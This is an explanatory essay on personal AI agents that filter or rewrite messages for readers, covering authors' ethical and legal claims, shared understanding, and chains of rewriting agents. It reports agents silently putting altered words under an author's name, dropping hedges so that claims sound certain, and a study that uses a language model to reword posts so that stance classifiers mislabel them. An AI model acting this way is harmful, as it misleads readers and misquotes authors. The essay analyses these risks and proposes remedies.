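A vague mark on an edited item is easier to live with than a specific one but less informative, and how much information the user needs depends on the item. A man who has his agent filter out spiders loses almost nothing if it silently turns one into a leaf in a stranger's holiday photograph. He would lose much more if it silently edited his landlord's message about an infestation. He could reasonably choose silent edits for strangers' pictures, with a weekly count in his digest, and specific marks for messages addressed to him.

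He can't safely make that choice if the agent is bad at telling the two kinds of item apart, or if he will have forgotten by spring that he made it. So restoring originals should stay on even for people who turn off every other mark. The agent would then let him scroll past the leaves and interrupt him only when he was about to send one of the pictures to someone else.

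## What authors can object to, in ethics and in law

A user can agree to have the messages she receives rewritten, but the people who wrote them usually don't know that her agent exists. Only she sees the agent's marks, logs and digests. The neighbour who posted about Mill Road might reasonably object to not being told.

If the agent only hid the post, the neighbour's objection would be weak. Nobody owes a writer their attention, and the neighbour is no worse off than if the woman had scrolled past. The neighbour has a stronger objection to a silent rewrite, because the woman then judges the neighbour by words that appear under the neighbour's name but that the neighbour didn't choose. Only she sees the altered post, so the neighbour can't correct it.

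People sometimes choose harsh words with care, and they may want others to know they are angry, so replacing those words with nicer ones doesn't help much.

But people reword each other constantly. Suppose the woman's husband reads the group at breakfast and tells her, "They're closing Mill Road on Monday, and next door is livid." He has dropped the insult and changed nearly every word, yet he hasn't wronged anyone, because she knows she is hearing his version. The complaint is therefore about presenting the new words as the author's rather than about changing them, and an agent that clearly marks its rewrites should avoid most of it.

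Film directors have argued that a disclaimer isn't enough when someone else alters their work. In 2006 a US court stopped four companies from selling cleaned-up copies of films. Michael Apted, then president of the Directors Guild of America, said in the guild's *US Federal Court Rules in Favor of Copyright Protection* (2006) that the film still carries the director's name "no matter how many disclaimers are put on the film". He had a point, since people often remember a name and forget the caveat. But he was talking about discs sold to the public, whereas a softened post reaches only the person who asked for the softening. His argument is stronger if one provider's default settings soften the same author's posts for a million users.

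The reader also has a claim to decide how she takes in what people send her. She may skip paragraphs, or ask a friend to open a letter and tell her whether it is bad news. In *Family Entertainment and Copyright Act of 2005* (2005), a report on a bill about filtering films at home, the House Judiciary Committee wanted viewers to be able to skip limited parts of a film whether or not anyone else would find them objectionable. eyeo's *German court decision*, a statement from the company behind the ad blocker Adblock Plus, similarly argues that no company should stop users from choosing their own browser settings, though eyeo has an obvious interest in saying so.

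The two claims conflict less than they seem to. The reader's claim is about what she has to look at, and it doesn't cover being misled about somebody else. By switching off the marks, she can give up her own interest in knowing what changed, but not the neighbour's interest in not being misquoted. The neighbour loses little while she remembers the rule, because she isn't really deceived, but the neighbour has a real grievance once she has forgotten it.

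### A letter, a post, an article and an insult

How fully a mark or the author's consent answers the complaint depends on what the agent is rewriting. Suppose the woman's sister spends a week on a letter that says, "You missed Mum's birthday, and I've been angry with you since March." The agent shows "We missed you at Mum's birthday", with a badge to show that the wording isn't her sister's. The sister could still object that the only person she wrote the letter for won't read what she wrote.

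The sister's consent would remove the objection to rewriting her letter. The agent could easily ask for it by replying that it softens harsh messages sent to this inbox, but the woman may not want to reveal the filter. If her sister refuses, the woman could still save the letter for a better day, or the agent could tell her in its own words that her sister is angry about the birthday.

For the Mill Road post, marking the text as rewritten is nearly enough, because the original stays online for everyone else. Asking hundreds of strangers for consent would be unworkable, and requiring it would let each of them veto how the woman reads her own feed.

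A news publisher has more to lose from a marked rewrite, because its objection is often to errors. A label would not have corrected the false summaries that appeared under the BBC's name. A rewrite could also turn "police are questioning a man" into "police have caught the killer", a claim the reporter had reasons not to make. But requiring consent would go too far here as well. A publisher could refuse, perhaps for commercial reasons, to let software simplify an article for someone who struggles with long sentences. IPKat's *To block or not to block, that is the question* (2025) notes that publishers regard ad blockers as a threat to their existence, and they might feel the same about an agent that cuts an article to three lines. It seems fairer for publishers to demand accuracy and easy access to the original than to demand that agents ask permission.

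The author of an abusive message has the weakest claim. Someone who writes "You're a disgrace" to hurt a woman can't complain that it didn't hurt her, and her agent doesn't need his permission to filter it. But he can still object if the agent attributes invented words to him. If it turns his tirade into an apology, she may forgive a man who isn't sorry. If it turns a vague insult into a threat, the police may question him about something he never wrote. An agent that describes the message in its own voice and keeps the original avoids both problems.

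### Suggesting the change to the author

Attribution is no longer a problem if the author makes the edit. *DeMod* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a ChatGPT-based tool that checks a post before its author publishes it on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The tool highlights words that might offend, explains why, and simulates how an audience might react. It then suggests a revision meant to keep the author's meaning and personal style, and the author decides whether to use it.

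There seems to be some demand for this. Li and colleagues surveyed 493 people. Of the 227 who posted on Weibo, only 21 said they never checked their posts for toxic content. But of the 112 who checked their own posts, only 11 thought that doing so met their needs. People said they couldn't always tell what would hurt others. In interviews, 26 of 30 participants wanted to know how audiences would see a post before they published it. The 35 people who tried the tool were positive about its accuracy and ease of use, but this doesn't show whether readers found the revised posts any less hurtful.

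With DeMod, the author approves the words published under their name, and every reader sees the same post. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh's DIY-MOD works on the reader's side, without the poster's approval. But an author's tool helps only if the author wants to be kinder. Authors also can't anticipate a stranger's phobia of jewellery, and no one would want every poster to try.

The author's consent may not be entirely free, either. One survey respondent worried about not knowing which words broke Weibo's rules. Someone who accepts milder wording because the platform might otherwise delete the post has chosen it, but under pressure that a reader's private filter doesn't create. A reader's agent could apply a little of the same pressure by telling the colleague, before he sends a harsh message, that it will arrive softened. He could then reword it himself or ask for it to go through unchanged.

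### Cutting films and adding to them

No court appears to have ruled on an AI agent that rewrites text for one reader. The closest American law is a statute on films, which distinguishes between removing content and replacing it.

Apted was celebrating *Clean Flicks of Colorado, LLC v. Steven Soderbergh* (2006), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado. CleanFlicks, a company in Utah, copied films onto a computer, deleted sex, nudity, profanity and gory violence, and sold the results on new discs. For each edited copy it sold or rented, someone had bought an original, so the studios arguably gained sales. Judge Richard Matsch still ruled for the studios, because CleanFlicks and the other companies in the case had made and distributed copies without permission. He rejected their defence of fair use, the rule that allows some unlicensed uses such as criticism. He wrote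 that copyright protects a work "in the form in which it was created", and that the studios could choose which audiences they wanted to reach.

The studios also claimed that the edited films were unauthorised derivative works. Matsch rejected this claim because the companies "add nothing new to these movies" and only deleted scenes and dialogue. An agent that writes a new sentence does add something. The U.S. Copyright Office's definition of a derivative work includes "editorial revisions" and "other modifications" if the result is an original work of authorship, so a rewrite probably fits this definition more easily than a cut does. It is an open question whether a machine's wording can count as authorship for this purpose.

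Adding something new could also help the agent's provider, because courts are more inclined to find fair use when a use adds new meaning or expression. In *Clean Flicks*, the studios argued that the edited films were derivative but not transformative, while the companies argued that they were transformative but not derivative. Both sides in a dispute over an AI rewrite would face the same awkward choice of arguments.

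While the case was pending, Congress passed the Family Movie Act, which took the sellers of home-filtering technology out of the lawsuit. The exemption, in section 110(11) of Title 17 of the U.S. Code, allows a member of a household, or software working at their direction, to make "limited portions" of a film's sound or picture imperceptible during private viewing at home. The film must come from an authorised copy, and the software must not create a fixed copy of the altered version.

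"Limited" allows fairly large cuts. The House Judiciary Committee thought that cutting 20 minutes from a 100-minute film would easily qualify, even if it removed every violent scene. But under the statute, making something imperceptible doesn't include adding sound or pictures "over or in place of existing content". The exemption therefore covers a parent's software that mutes a swear word, but not software that dubs in a milder one. It also wouldn't cover replacing a needle in a scene with an invented background. A plain black box over the needle is harder to classify, since it depends on whether a black box is "content".

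Congress also protected the technology's makers from trademark claims, provided they showed a clear notice that the film differed from the version its director or copyright holder intended. The committee had in mind a large-print screen at the start of the film, like the FBI's piracy warnings. A feed has no start, so this kind of notice suits it less well.

This is the clearest legal parallel to the author's complaint, but it covers films, not posts or emails. It is also only an exemption, and under the statute it should not be read as giving copyright owners further rights. Replacing a word therefore isn't illegal merely because the exemption doesn't cover it. A court would have to apply the ordinary rules, including fair use, and decide whether the agent had made a copy at all.

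Keeping a log of every original and every rewrite makes an agent safer for the user but legally riskier. For a film, such a log would be the kind of fixed copy that forfeits the exemption. An agent that discards each rewrite immediately after displaying it least resembles CleanFlicks.

Physical books suggest that a rule based on copying could give strange results. The Art Law Blog (2006) reports the writer Tim Lee's argument that nobody would object to a business that bought books, blacked out the naughty words and resold them, since it would make no new copies. Pasting milder words over the naughty ones also makes no new copy, but it is much closer to what authors complain about.

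### Whether Section 230 covers a rewrite

Another American law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, protects online services from many lawsuits over other people's content. It also protects filters. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 47*, a company isn't liable for giving people "the technical means to restrict access" to material they find objectionable. Removal fits this wording well, and a warning that covers a post until the user clicks also fits. An agent that replaces "idiots" with "people" arguably restricts access to the insult, but it also supplies new text, which is hard to describe as restricting access.

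The list of software functions in the U.S. Code's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* includes "filter", "screen", "digest", "reorganize" and "translate". Some of these functions change words, and a provider of a rewriting agent would surely point to "digest" and "translate". But the list only defines who counts as an "access software provider". It doesn't protect everything such a provider does, and it doesn't mention making a message more polite.

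The provider might have a stronger defense in Section 230's best-known rule, under which nobody may treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* cites an influential appeals court decision holding that this rule covers a publisher's traditional choices, including whether to "alter content". So a company doesn't automatically lose its protection by making a light edit.

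This protection covers only information that someone else provided. In April 2026, Meta defeated claims over anti-Rohingya posts because third parties had supplied the content, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Class Suit Against Meta Over Facebook Content* (2026). The provider of a rewriting agent may not be able to make the same defense, because the current text of the U.S. Code's *Title 47, Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs* counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a source of it.

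The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, addressed editing in a 2008 case about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com. It said that an editor who corrects spelling keeps the protection, but one who deletes "not" from "did not steal the artwork" loses it, because the edit creates the libel. On that reasoning, the provider of an agent that only trims an insult has a decent argument for protection. If the agent makes the neighbour appear to accuse a councillor of taking bribes, the provider would struggle to blame the neighbour, because the accusation came from the agent. Labels carry a smaller version of the same risk, since the provider is the source of a false note such as "this author has a criminal record".

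Even developers of tools that only remove content have had trouble getting a court to rule on them. Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to release a browser extension that would unfollow all of a Facebook user's friends, groups and pages, leaving the newsfeed effectively empty. Meta had threatened the developer of an earlier version. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the institute sued on his behalf in May 2024, asking a court to declare that Section 230 protected the tool. The court dismissed the case that November, and the institute now lists it as concluded.

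Zuckerman lost because he hadn't yet written the extension. Goldman explains in *Attempt to Weaponize Section 230(c)(2)(B) Fails on Ripeness Grounds* that the judge refused to give an advisory opinion about a tool whose workings nobody could yet describe, and didn't decide any of the Section 230 questions. The dismissal was without prejudice, so Zuckerman could sue again, as the Knight First Amendment Institute stressed in *Federal Judge Says Challenge in Zuckerman v. Meta Cannot Go Forward Yet*. Goldman also doubted how much a victory would have achieved, since Meta might still have been able to block the extension by technical means.

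A developer who builds first and waits for a lawsuit takes a different risk, which is the cost of defending it. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's attempt to appeal a lower court's denial of Section 230 protection before the case had been decided (*People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2026). The judges described the law as "a defense to liability—not immunity from suit" (quoted in MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity*, 2026). Meta can afford to keep fighting in the lower court, but someone who gives away a browser extension probably can't, and may withdraw it even if the law is on their side.

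### Changing a page in the reader's browser

A German case suggests that removal is not always the legally safe option. The publisher Axel Springer has spent years trying to stop Adblock Plus. heise online's *Copyright* reports that the company turned to copyright after its claims under competition law failed in 2018.

A browser reads the publisher's file for a web page, builds a temporary outline of the page in memory, and draws what the user sees from that outline. Adblock Plus either stops the browser from fetching an advertisement or hides it after it loads. The publisher Axel Springer argued that the page is a computer program, that the outline is one form of that program, and that changing the outline is therefore an unauthorised reworking. In 2023 an appeal court in Hamburg rejected this argument, holding that the blocker affects only how the program runs and does not change the program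 itself.

In *Werbeblocker IV* (2025), the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, overturned that part of the decision. The Hamburg judges hadn't said clearly which code they were treating as the protected program. They had also contradicted themselves, finding both that the blocker only influenced the running of the program and that it changed code "actively and directly". The Hamburg court now has to examine whether the page generates protected code in the browser. If the blocker reworks such code, the court must also decide whether the publisher agreed to the change or the law allows it anyway.

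Wolters Kluwer's *What is a computer program anyway?* points out that the court mainly demanded a closer look at the technology and didn't endorse Springer's interpretation. No new decision from Hamburg seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

The case matters for personal agents because many of them work the same way. Hiding or rewriting a post in the browser changes the page's outline, so both could infringe copyright in Germany if Springer eventually wins, whether or not the user sees a mark. Because the dispute is about code, it doesn't address the difference between hiding a sentence and inventing one.

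It could also apply to ordinary content. In 2016 a faulty block list entry made Adblock Plus hide some of Springer's editorial items along with the advertising, and the Hamburg court saw no relevant difference between the two. Springer had separately argued that the visible design of its pages was a protected work. The Hamburg court found that Springer hadn't shown this, and the Bundesgerichtshof didn't reopen the point. Neither court had to decide what happens when software changes the words of an article.

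### The right of integrity

The author's complaint fits best with the moral right of integrity, a part of copyright law that protects reputation rather than income. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, lets authors object to any "distortion, mutilation or other modification" of a work that would harm their honour or reputation. American law expressly recognises this right only for some works of visual art, such as paintings.

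That is partly why the directors needed the studios in *Clean Flicks*. The studios won the case on their rights over copying and distribution. Apted objected to strangers altering directors' work, but the ruling protected the studios, which already cut films themselves for airlines and television.

The House Judiciary Committee dismissed the directors' objection to home filtering because films already had scenes and swear words cut and the edges of the picture cropped, sometimes without the director's consent. The committee saw no difference when a viewer blocked something on her own television. This is a poor argument about what directors deserve, since one unwelcome edit doesn't excuse another. A better reason for the same conclusion is that the viewer's edit affects only her household, and she knows about it.

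An AI rewrite would be an unusual test of the right of integrity, because making a text more polite might improve its author's reputation. The neighbour who called people idiots would have trouble proving that a politer version did any harm. A poet or a columnist known for her savage wit would have a better case, and an author whose meaning the agent had reversed would have the strongest. Even then, a court would have to decide whether harm to the author's reputation with one reader is enough, or whether to add up the harm across all readers who use the same agent.

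The author would have to find out what the agent had done before they could object. The neighbour's best clue might be a puzzling reply from the woman, and the proof would be in a log that only she and her agent's provider can open.

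## Shared conversation when readers see different versions

A private rewrite affects other readers as well as the author. The other members of the Mill Road group read the neighbour's original post, and they will talk to the woman about it without knowing that her copy is different.

Conversation relies on common ground, which is what the people in it know they have all seen or heard. If two people have both read a notice but neither knows the other has, one can't say "So, about Monday" and expect the other to follow.

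Suppose Omar, whose wife voted for the closure as a councillor, runs into the woman at the shop and asks, "Did you see what your neighbour wrote about the vote?" If her agent removed the post, she says, "No, what was it?" They find out right away that they saw different things, and he tells her what the post said.

If her agent rewrote the post, she says, "Yes, I thought it was fair enough." She means that people are entitled to disagree with the council. Omar thinks she means it's fair to call his wife an idiot. Neither has any reason to ask what the other read, because the reply makes sense to both. He is colder the next time they meet, and she doesn't know why.

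Removal can cause the same problem if she nods along out of politeness, but a rewrite makes it much more likely because she believes she has read the post. *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (2025), which examines chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system, points out that when a conversation goes smoothly, it is hard to tell what the participants actually share. A good rewrite produces very little of the friction that would reveal the gaps.

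A badge on the post would help only the woman. If she remembers it, she can say, "My agent toned that down. What did it say?" Omar sees no badge, so he can't allow for the change. The problem grows with the size of the group. If each member independently has a one-in-five chance of reading a rewritten version, the chance that everyone has read the original is 64 percent in a group of two and 17 percent in a group of eight.

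### "Filter Babel"

*Filter Babel* (Sarkar, 2026) describes the extreme case of this in a thought experiment. A woman called Maya lives among news, dramas and even companions that software generates for her alone. At work she has fourteen messages, which the senders' agents drafted and her own agent redrafted in the tone she prefers, "direct, positive, slightly formal". Her replies go back through similar chains. When a colleague mentions a documentary about the 1996 Everest disaster, Maya nods because she has seen one too, but hers was made for her and she doesn't ask whether they saw the same film.

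Sarkar argues that words get part of their meaning from experience, so people who share no experiences will gradually mean different things by the same words. Each person would end up with something like what the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called a private language, which only its speaker can understand. This would normally make conversation impossible, but AI translators would keep it going, so people would seem to understand each other while sharing less and less.

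The strong version of this claim seems unlikely for people who live on the same street. "Monday" and "Mill Road" refer to things outside anyone's feed, and a driver who reaches a barrier across the road will learn that it is closed, whatever her agent told her. The claim is more plausible for things that people know only through a screen, such as a documentary or how angry the other side is. Sarkar offers no data but suggests testing it by pairing people who have spent a long time with different personalised media, letting them talk through an AI, and checking whether they draw different conclusions from conversations that both thought went well.

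*Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* (Aoyama, Chujo and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype chat system in which two people never see the same conversation. Each talks to an agent that stands in for the other. If Alice mentions that she went to the cinema, her agent passes the fact to Bob's agent, which brings it up when it fits his conversation. One proposed setting discards how strongly each person feels and delivers everything with the same high enthusiasm, so Bob would not learn that Alice had sounded miserable about going alone.

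Machine translation is the closest thing to this that people have used for years. *Difficulties in establishing common ground in multiparty groups using machine translation* (2009) studied groups of three, with one member each from China, Korea and Japan, and reports that people who communicate this way have various problems building common ground. Better translation may not fully solve these problems. Jensen and Bjørn, in *Machine Translation Effect on Communication*, expected translation quality to largely determine how communication went, and found that it didn't. Sarkar's reading is that people work out meaning between themselves as they go. They can do this partly because they know a machine is translating and expect some odd phrasing, a warning that Omar and the woman didn't have.

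Sarkar doesn't conclude that everyone should read the same things, because people need experiences that others haven't had if they are to bring something of their own to a conversation. Sarkar quotes the technologist Jaron Lanier: "You have to be somebody before you can share yourself." Personalisation could also make people harder to fool. An AI tutor could learn a user's blind spots, show her conflicting evidence and make her judge its sources. But Sarkar adds that a company supplying both the tutor and the rest of her media would have a conflict of interest.

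### Echo chambers

The oldest objection to letting users choose their own filters is that they will choose to hear only people who agree with them. Hogg and colleagues list entrenched echo chambers and fragmented norms among the risks of middleware. A personal agent makes it even easier to filter out opposing views, because a user can do it with a single instruction, such as "hide anything in favour of the closure".

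Recent evidence addresses this only indirectly. In the field experiment on X, moving hostile political posts down the feed made people slightly warmer towards the opposing party, so filtering doesn't necessarily divide people. But the researchers chose that filter, and it targeted hostility rather than disagreement. Someone who filters out a whole point of view might well become less tolerant of it. Forcing variety on people also has a drawback, since posts they hadn't asked for made feeds less pleasant in the six-month ranking trial.

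Defenders of rewriting can reply that it opens people to views they would otherwise shut out, as the reframed headlines did for some conservatives. Aoyama and colleagues propose a setting for two people who tend to argue heatedly about politics. It would drop the outbursts and convey each person's core arguments sympathetically. They haven't tested it, but the idea is reasonable.

Suppose a cyclist writes in the Mill Road group, "I'm sick of nearly dying so you lot can save four minutes." An agent that removes hostile posts would hide this. A rewriting agent might show the woman "Closing the road would make cycling much safer", which gives her an argument for the closure that she hadn't considered. But she wouldn't know that he is frightened, and he would think he had told her. So rewriting can show people in an echo chamber the other side's opinions while hiding how much those opinions matter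 to the people who hold them. That is still an improvement for someone who would otherwise have read nothing from cyclists.

### Chains of agents

The cyclist may also have drafted his post with AI, which may have changed his meaning before the reader's agent saw it. In a user study by Abdulhai and colleagues, extensive use of a language model led to a nearly 70 percent increase in essays that stayed neutral on the question they were supposed to answer.

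A work message can easily pass through four rewrites. A colleague's agent drafts it from his notes, the recipient's agent softens it, and she forwards it to her manager, whose two agents tidy it and then summarise it. Suppose the colleague wrote in his notes, "We can sign on Friday if the auditors agree." If each rewrite independently has a 95 percent chance of preserving the condition about the auditors, the chance that all four preserve it is 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent. After ten rewrites, it would be about 60 percent.

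The assumption of independence is the weak point in this calculation, because some qualifications are much easier to lose than others. Suppose that 80 percent are too prominent for any rewrite to drop, and that each rewrite keeps 75 percent of the others. One rewrite still preserves 95 percent overall, but four in a row preserve 86 percent, compared with 81 percent under independence. If instead only 5 percent are fragile and the first rewrite drops them all, the figure stays at 95 percent however long the chain. It could also fall below 81 percent, if the first rewrite turns a condition into an aside and the second then cuts the aside.

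In experiments, the changes caused by repeated rewriting have sometimes levelled off and sometimes kept building. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models paraphrase single sentences up to five times, feeding each output back in. For scientific findings, most of the change in how certain a sentence sounded came in the first rewrite, but for sentences from radiology reports the change kept building. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 percent of the radiology sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. If each paraphrase had independently affected 20 percent of the sentences, the total after five would have been 67 percent, so simple multiplication overstated the damage. Belem and colleagues don't know why the results differed between the two kinds of text, but the radiology sentences had about three times as many hedging words that a paraphrase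 could remove.

Users also can't count on different models to cancel out each other's errors. *Voice Under Revision* measured 13 features of personal stories and found that models from three companies shifted all 13 in the same direction.

Very long chains of rewrites can change a story's basic facts. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), small models translated news items out of English and back, up to 100 times. One item originally reported that a lorry driver was fined because his load of slabs had wrecked a passing car. After 100 round trips through Thai, it described an explosion and a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation for hitting a rock. Stricter instructions and less random output reduced the distortion. The models had only seven to nine billion parameters and are now old, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

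*Lost Before Translation* used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and a more realistic task. Each agent in a chain of 100 received a text and had to share "the important parts" with the next. The researchers tracked 26 details in one text, a 195-word story about a city council's plan to renovate three libraries. On average, 8.8 survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived, but hedges typically lasted one step. People who read the final version answered 42 percent of factual questions correctly, compared with 81 percent for the original. Only 1 percent could identify the councilman who had opposed the plan.

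The instruction encouraged the agents to cut, so a chain of careful rewrites should preserve more. But readers may not notice what was lost. In a related test with texts about artificial sweeteners, people found the final versions in the chain more credible than the originals, whether the originals were hedged or assertive.

The result most relevant to personal agents is that rewriting posts for a human reader changed their mood more than 100 steps between agents did. After those 100 steps, 96 percent of anxious posts still read as anxious to the model that judged them. When the researchers then told a model to share the text with a human reader, that figure fell to 27 percent, and more than half of the posts read as hopeful. For angry posts, the figure fell from 94 to 59 percent. A personal agent always writes for a human reader, so it may change the mood of a message more than all the agents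 before it.

People normally catch misunderstandings by asking. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, cites research finding that speakers start to repair a problem of understanding about once every 1.4 minutes, and do so less when they know they are talking to an artificial agent. In the paper's hypothetical example, a head of state asks an AI assistant to write to the defence ministry but doesn't say whether the ministry should prepare for an action or carry it out. The assistant assumes the second. The ministry's assistant reads the letter as an order, and the minister takes the summary's lack of hedging as a sign of urgency. Each mistake is ordinary, and nobody asks whether the head of state meant now. An agent could be designed to ask, and one question from the first assistant would have been enough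 to prevent the misunderstanding.

A single agent can also create a chain by storing what it reads and using it later. Kwon (2026) found in *Manufactured Confidence* that two commercial memory tools recorded a casual, hedged remark as fact, while a store that kept the original words did not. If the woman's sister writes, "We'll probably be in Spain in June," an agent using one of those tools may tell her in May that her sister will be away next month.

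### How authors adapt

People who know that software will read their messages first will start writing for the software. Some of this is harmless or even useful. The woman's tenant might put "no heating, baby in the flat, repair needed today" in the first line, where a summary is unlikely to omit it. A colleague with something delicate to say might phone instead of writing.

Other adaptations make things worse for everyone else. Suppose the tenant wants a complaint to read as 6 out of 10 for urgency and has learned that landlords' agents take off about 3 points, so he writes it at 9. A landlord with an agent reads a 6, but one without an agent reads a 9 and may decide that she needs an agent too. The agents then have more exaggeration to tone down, and real emergencies become harder to tell from ordinary complaints.

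Authors may also try to get past a filter. In *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Social Media*, He, Tang and Chen (2026) use a language model to reword posts so that software classifies their stance differently but people should still read them the same way. They want to help authors reach readers who disagree with them, which many people would welcome. But they tested how software labeled the posts, not whether the posts reached anyone new. The same method could also help an author reach a woman who had asked not to hear from people like him.

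### Keeping a shared original

The simplest remedy is to attach a permanent link to the original to every rewrite. When Omar looks offended, the woman can open the neighbour's post on her phone and see the words he saw. Public posts usually have a link already, but a private message would need an identifier that both people's software kept, and the link would stop working if the author deleted the message. A link also helps only once somebody suspects a problem, and Omar and the woman parted without suspecting anything.

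Agents could also pass on the original with their own version, so that each agent works from the source rather than the previous rewrite. In the example with the auditors, the manager's last agent would then have a 95 percent chance of preserving the condition, however many agents had handled the message. It could also check its summary against the original. If agents can compare their summaries only with the previous version, "may sign" can become "expects to sign" and then "will sign", because each version looks close enough to the one before.

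*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) provides good experimental support for this. Liu had chains of eight agents play small games with hidden rules. Each agent played once and left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. By the end, the chain had learned about as much as a single agent with a full memory learned in four games. When each agent could read the full record of earlier games before writing its note, not just the last note, the chain recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss in the games where it was largest, even though the notes were no longer. Liu's agents passed on lessons rather than messages, but in both cases the loss comes from summarising a summary. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to building the software around AI agents, similarly advises restoring a person's own words verbatim after a summary.

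Passing on originals reduces privacy, because every agent in the chain, and perhaps the company behind it, receives the full text. It also requires deciding what counts as the original. This should be the version the colleague approved, because his rough notes to his own agent might include comments he never meant to send, such as "stall them, I haven't read the contract". The approved version may still contain errors he missed in his agent's draft.

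Limits on rewriting make most sense in groups that have to decide something together. If residents are agreeing on a letter to the council, everyone needs to see the same draft. An agent that softens "we demand" to "we would like" for one member could lead her to sign a letter she would have refused to sign. The group could agree that agents may hide or label messages in that thread but not reword them. Or it could adopt one softened version for everybody, which would preserve common ground but amount to moderation, and people would argue about who should do it.

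A milder rule would be to tell the group how many members are reading edited versions, without naming them. Omar might then have asked the woman what she had read. Telling a group of forty that six members use rewriting wouldn't reveal who they were, but in a family chat of four, everyone would guess.

Sarkar suggests that platforms measure how much of what each user sees is also seen by others, and make sure that many people regularly encounter the same item. The essay acknowledges that people can still understand the same item differently. If Omar and the woman had both read the word "idiots", they might still have disagreed about the neighbour's post, but they would at least have been discussing the same version of it.
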